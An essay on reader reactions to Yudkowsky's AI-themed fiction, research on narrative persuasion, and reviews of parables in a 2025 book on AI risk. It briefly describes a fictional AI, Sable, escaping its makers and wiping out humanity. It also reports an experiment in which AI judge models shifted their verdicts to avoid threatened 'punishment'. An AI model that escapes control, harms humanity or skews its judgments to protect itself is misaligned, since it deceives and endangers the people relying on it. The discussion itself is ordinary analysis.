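
An early commenter wrote that "Failed Utopia #4-2" explained Yudkowsky's idea of a failed utopia much better than his explanations had, and gave "Empathy" as the reason. Another comment praised the story as an intuition pump but didn't say which intuition it prompted. When Less Wrong reran the story in 2013, the summary mentioned that some readers had found the ideas easier to grasp in this form. But a reader could understand what Yudkowsky disliked about the AI's world and still want to live there, as many did.

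The clearest sign of persuasion is that Z. M. Davis gave twenty dollars to Yudkowsky's institute on the spot. Davis was frightened, but had also worked out why Stephen and Helen could not hold out for a reunion, writing that "you probably can't sulk for twenty years straight", even if everything you care about depends on it. Davis concluded more generally that an AI can change what people value without touching their brains, which no character in the story states.

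Davis replied four years later, not disputing that reasoning but explaining the motives behind it. Both the older and the younger Davis wanted a world without strict gender roles, so a plot that sorted humanity into men and women was bound to look especially bad to them, and the younger one had tried "to appear as horrified as possible". If this is right, the story worked partly because it offended a political sympathy Davis already had. It is also a reason to be careful with the other comments, since people write them for an audience, and someone who says the AI's paradise sounds delightful may be performing too.

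### Readers who took away another lesson

Yudkowsky had said he hoped some of these posts would make people more hopeful about a transhumanist future. A reader named Russell told him that "Failed Utopia #4-2" did the opposite. He wrote that the story's message, taken seriously, was that transhumanism offers nothing of value and that people should "shun it and embrace ignorance and death" and hope that God exists.

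Other readers corrected him but disagreed about the moral. One thought it was that powerful AI is coming and that guiding it well is harder than it looks. Another thought it was that nobody should call an AI friendly before thinking of every last thing. Someone added the corollary that "you haven't thought of every last thing", and someone else concluded that it might be better not to let an AI improve itself at all. Each step is reasonable, and together they lead from "build it carefully" to "don't build it". Much later, a commenter wrote that, from the perspective of 2023, people should have been encouraged to build an AI like the one in the story. By then the commenter evidently expected something worse.

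Some readers disliked the writing. One described the story as a thousand words of description, a thousand of lecture by the withered figure and a thousand of outrage, and complained that the characters stand in a blank room hearing about things that have already happened. The reader who objected in 2013 to how the story treats women gave it as one reason for not recommending Yudkowsky's collected posts to anyone without "large disclaimers", although the posts seemed to contain a lot of value.

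One admirer was sad that Yudkowsky was devoting his life to AI instead of writing fiction, and suggested he might reach more people by doing both at once.

### Peter Watts and the novella

The novella also reached people who did not read the blog. Peter Watts, whose novel *Blindsight* had been a finalist for the Hugo Award, recommended it on his own site while the instalments were still appearing, and told his readers to catch up before the genocide started. His post, *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, compared it to a 1950s first-contact story by a Jonathan Swift who knew game theory. He liked the absurd humour and the biology of the aliens, writing that there were "no wrinkly-headed sock puppets here". He also liked that the action so far consisted of people tearing their hair out around a conference table.

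Yudkowsky put Watts's comparison with Swift at the top of the novella's contents page. The comparison is good advertising, but Watts was praising the story as entertainment with ideas in it, and he did not write that it had changed his views. His warning against treating one's own culture as a universal standard is close to what a relativist would have said before reading the story.

His commenters disagreed, as science fiction readers do. One said they had never had their mind "blown so many times in so few paragraphs" and added Overcoming Bias to their list of favourite sites. Another enjoyed the story but thought it broke little new ground, and listed earlier authors who had used game theory or aliens with horrible family lives, from Murray Leinster in 1945 to Iain Banks.

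A third commenter, who signed as H, stopped believing the story because of a plot detail and felt nothing for the Babyeater children. The crew's software translates an entire alien library correctly, yet it cannot make sense of the ship's own financial markets once news of the aliens reaches them. H called the story "low on poetry" and said it engaged "just my frontal lobes". Another commenter had already called this lack of sympathy a form of selective sociopathy, and H answered that the aliens were fictional.

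Readers of the blog had been asking Yudkowsky what values aliens might have, so the novella's first audience already had the question in mind and often knew his answer. Even so, one reader at first expected the Babyeaters to be the heroes, and supposed that eating children would turn out to be a triumph of reason over population growth, a sort of boot camp for overcoming bias. The reader who had wanted the story moved to another site gave up at the third part and said the blog had jumped the shark.

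In a later discussion, one member of Less Wrong recalled that a link to "Three Worlds Collide", probably from TV Tropes, had first brought them to the site. Another often recommended the story to friends, who received it fairly well. At least twice, readers converted it into e-book files so that others could read it away from a computer screen.

Sharing the novella did not guarantee that its point came across. One reader gave it to a friend who believed in reincarnation. The friend found it one of the most uplifting stories he had ever read, provided it ended with humanity accepting the aliens' changes. All The Tropes treats the common preference for this "Normal Ending" as a failure of craft, because Yudkowsky, who is generally considered a good writer, had meant the other ending, in which Huygens is destroyed, to be more compelling. That criticism assumes he was trying to persuade readers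 that destroying Huygens was right. He had called the novella an illustration of some points about ethics, and a reader can take those points from either ending.

One reader of "Three Worlds Collide" enjoyed the novella, more or less agreed with it and "filed it away". About six months later, the reader woke up screaming one morning with the thought "It's WRONG to be right!" The reader still believed that human individuality was worth almost any number of lives, but was now frightened by how easily they could believe it.

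### Experiments on persuasion by stories

Psychologists have studied both of these reactions, H's detachment and the delayed shock, with more ordinary stories. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock used the word "transportation" for being so absorbed in a story that the reader pictures the scenes, feels for the characters and stops noticing her surroundings. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000) reports four experiments with 97, 69, 274 and 258 participants. The main text was "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping centre.

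Green and Brock measured absorption with a questionnaire. The more absorbed people were, the more they agreed with beliefs that the story suggested, such as that shopping centres are dangerous and that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference. In the second experiment, they asked readers to mark anything that seemed false, and the more absorbed readers marked fewer passages. H's comment seems to show the opposite case, a reader who was not absorbed and noticed something false, although it is unclear whether the false detail ended H's absorption or H was already bored and went looking for one.

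The same doubt applies to the first three experiments. The researchers did not control who became absorbed, so people who already thought shopping centres dangerous may have found the story more gripping. The fourth experiment addressed this by changing how people read. Some had instructions to focus on the surface of the text, for example by looking for words too hard for a child. They were less absorbed and agreed less with the story afterwards.

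In Markus Appel and Tobias Richter's *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007), 81 people read either a story containing false claims about the real world or a control story without them. The false claims had a large effect on beliefs straight after reading, and a larger one in the group that answered two weeks later. Readers were also less certain of their beliefs straight after reading, but their certainty was back to normal after two weeks. One explanation is that people still remember a claim after forgetting that it came from a story, which was their reason to doubt it.

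Appel and Richter's experiment was small, with about twenty people in each group if they divided participants evenly by story and by delay. In 2020 Corinna Oschatz and Caroline Marker combined the studies that had measured effects after a delay, and found that the influence of stories tends to last, but not that it generally grows. The reader who woke up screaming is not much of an example of Appel and Richter's effect, because that effect concerns beliefs, and this reader's belief stayed the same while the feeling about it changed.

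Kurt Braddock and James Dillard's 2016 meta-analysis of experiments gives the best estimate of how much stories persuade on average.

| Outcome | Studies | Participants | Correlation with exposure to a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 37 | 7,376 | 0.17 |
| Attitudes | 40 | 7,132 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 28 | 5,211 | 0.17 |
| Behaviour | 5 | 978 | 0.23 |

A correlation of 0.17 is small. If half the people in an experiment read a story, and half of all the participants end up holding the belief it favours, this correlation means that about 58 or 59 of every hundred readers hold the belief, compared with 41 or 42 non-readers. That is a real difference across a large readership, but most readers would have thought the same without the story. The figure for behaviour is the highest but rests on only five studies.

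These numbers compare people who encountered a story with people who did not. Yudkowsky could also have written an essay, and the evidence that stories persuade better than essays is weaker. Fuyuan Shen and colleagues (2015) pooled 25 studies of health messages with 9,330 participants and found an average correlation of only 0.06 in favour of stories. Stories in audio or video had a reliable effect, but printed ones did not. Braddock and Dillard, using a different set of studies, found that the medium made no difference. Another review of health messages, by Simon Zebregs and colleagues (2015), found that statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more effect on what people intended to do. Davis's donation is a single case that would fit this pattern.

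This research is also hard to apply to "Failed Utopia #4-2" because the experiments mostly test whether readers come to believe claims that a story presents as true. Yudkowsky's story makes such a claim about how badly the sexes are matched, but his verdict on the AI's world is a value judgment. He has to persuade readers to recoil from a world that gives people youth, safety and love, whereas "Murder at the Mall" never has to persuade anyone that the murder is bad.

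Nobody seems to have tested whether reading a story about a misaligned AI, by Yudkowsky or anyone else, makes people more worried about AI. The closest large study, *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), used news headlines. In three experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more throughout. Headlines don't have a character like Stephen to draw readers in, so the study can't show how much absorption in a story would add.

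Fiction about machines can also reassure people. Mara and Appel (2015) had visitors read a short science fiction story, an information leaflet or nothing before meeting a humanlike robot. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie.

### What later writers cited

The two stories are well known on Less Wrong, but the best-known later arguments about AI risk mostly rely on the essays and on Yudkowsky's 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems Are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, where he restated the thesis for an academic audience. For example, Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor cite the paper in a 2017 article on AI and extreme suffering when they describe human intuitions about value as complex and fragile.

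Critics also answered the abstract version of the argument. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, reconstructed the institute's case step by step, ending with an AI at odds with "the complex, fragile human value system". He thought the reasoning made sense for anyone who accepted the premises, but he did not accept them. To his credit, his reconstruction leaves out Stephen and the Babyeaters, since attacking the plot would not have refuted the argument.

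Later authors kept inventing cases, but usually shorter ones. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm (2012) imagined an unstoppable genie that gives humanity fifty years to write down the moral principles it will then enforce everywhere. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) opens with a fable about sparrows who plan to raise an owl as a helper before working out how to tame one. Later in the book, an AI told to make people happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. This example takes only a sentence, and hardly anyone replies that the outcome sounds like an improvement, so an author who wants agreement has good reason to prefer it to the temperate valley on Mars in "Failed Utopia #4-2".

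### Parables in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares used invented cases throughout *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and nearly every chapter begins with a parable. In one, life on Earth is a game between gods, each of whom has designed a species, and the other players are slow to see why the god of the hominids is winning. In another, birdlike aliens care deeply about having the correct number of stones in a nest, much like the Pebblesorters of 2008. The middle third of the book is a single story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its makers and eventually wipes out humanity, whereas Stephen's AI leaves people alive who might enjoy the result.

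Reviewers disagreed about whether this helped. Transformer's *Book Review* judged the parables "often effective at conveying the point but needlessly self-referential", citing the one about the gods, which begins by assuring readers that nothing of the sort ever happened. The reviewer worried more about the tone, because Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to monitor every large cluster of AI chips, and flourishes from fantasy novels "do not project competence" in people making such a large request.

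Collier, in *More Was Possible*, was harsher. She found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but less coherent, and "full of examples that don't quite make sense". A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that it offered parables and analogies where a reader would expect evidence. Another reader there thought aliens were the wrong material, arguing that the stranger a chapter's opening is, the fewer people it will reach. *Uncontrollable*, another introduction to AI risk, had used cooking, pizza orders and smartphones. The experiments on absorption don't show whether that reader was right, because a strange world can be absorbing too.

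According to Lawfare, the book combines creative logic with "persuasive prose", but its central thesis "remains unproven". The reviewer's open questions include how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI could really defeat humanity, neither of which a parable could answer.

The newsletter Changing Lanes opened its *Book Review* with a parable about an adventurer who explores ruins in a desert. In a later addition, the reviewer reported having shifted somewhat towards the book's view that AI systems can have something like goals, because of an experiment in which AI models judged pieces of work. The models gave favourable verdicts about 74% of the time, but only 3% of the time when told that a favourable verdict on the same work would bring "punishment". The reviewer's opinion of the book's prose had not changed.
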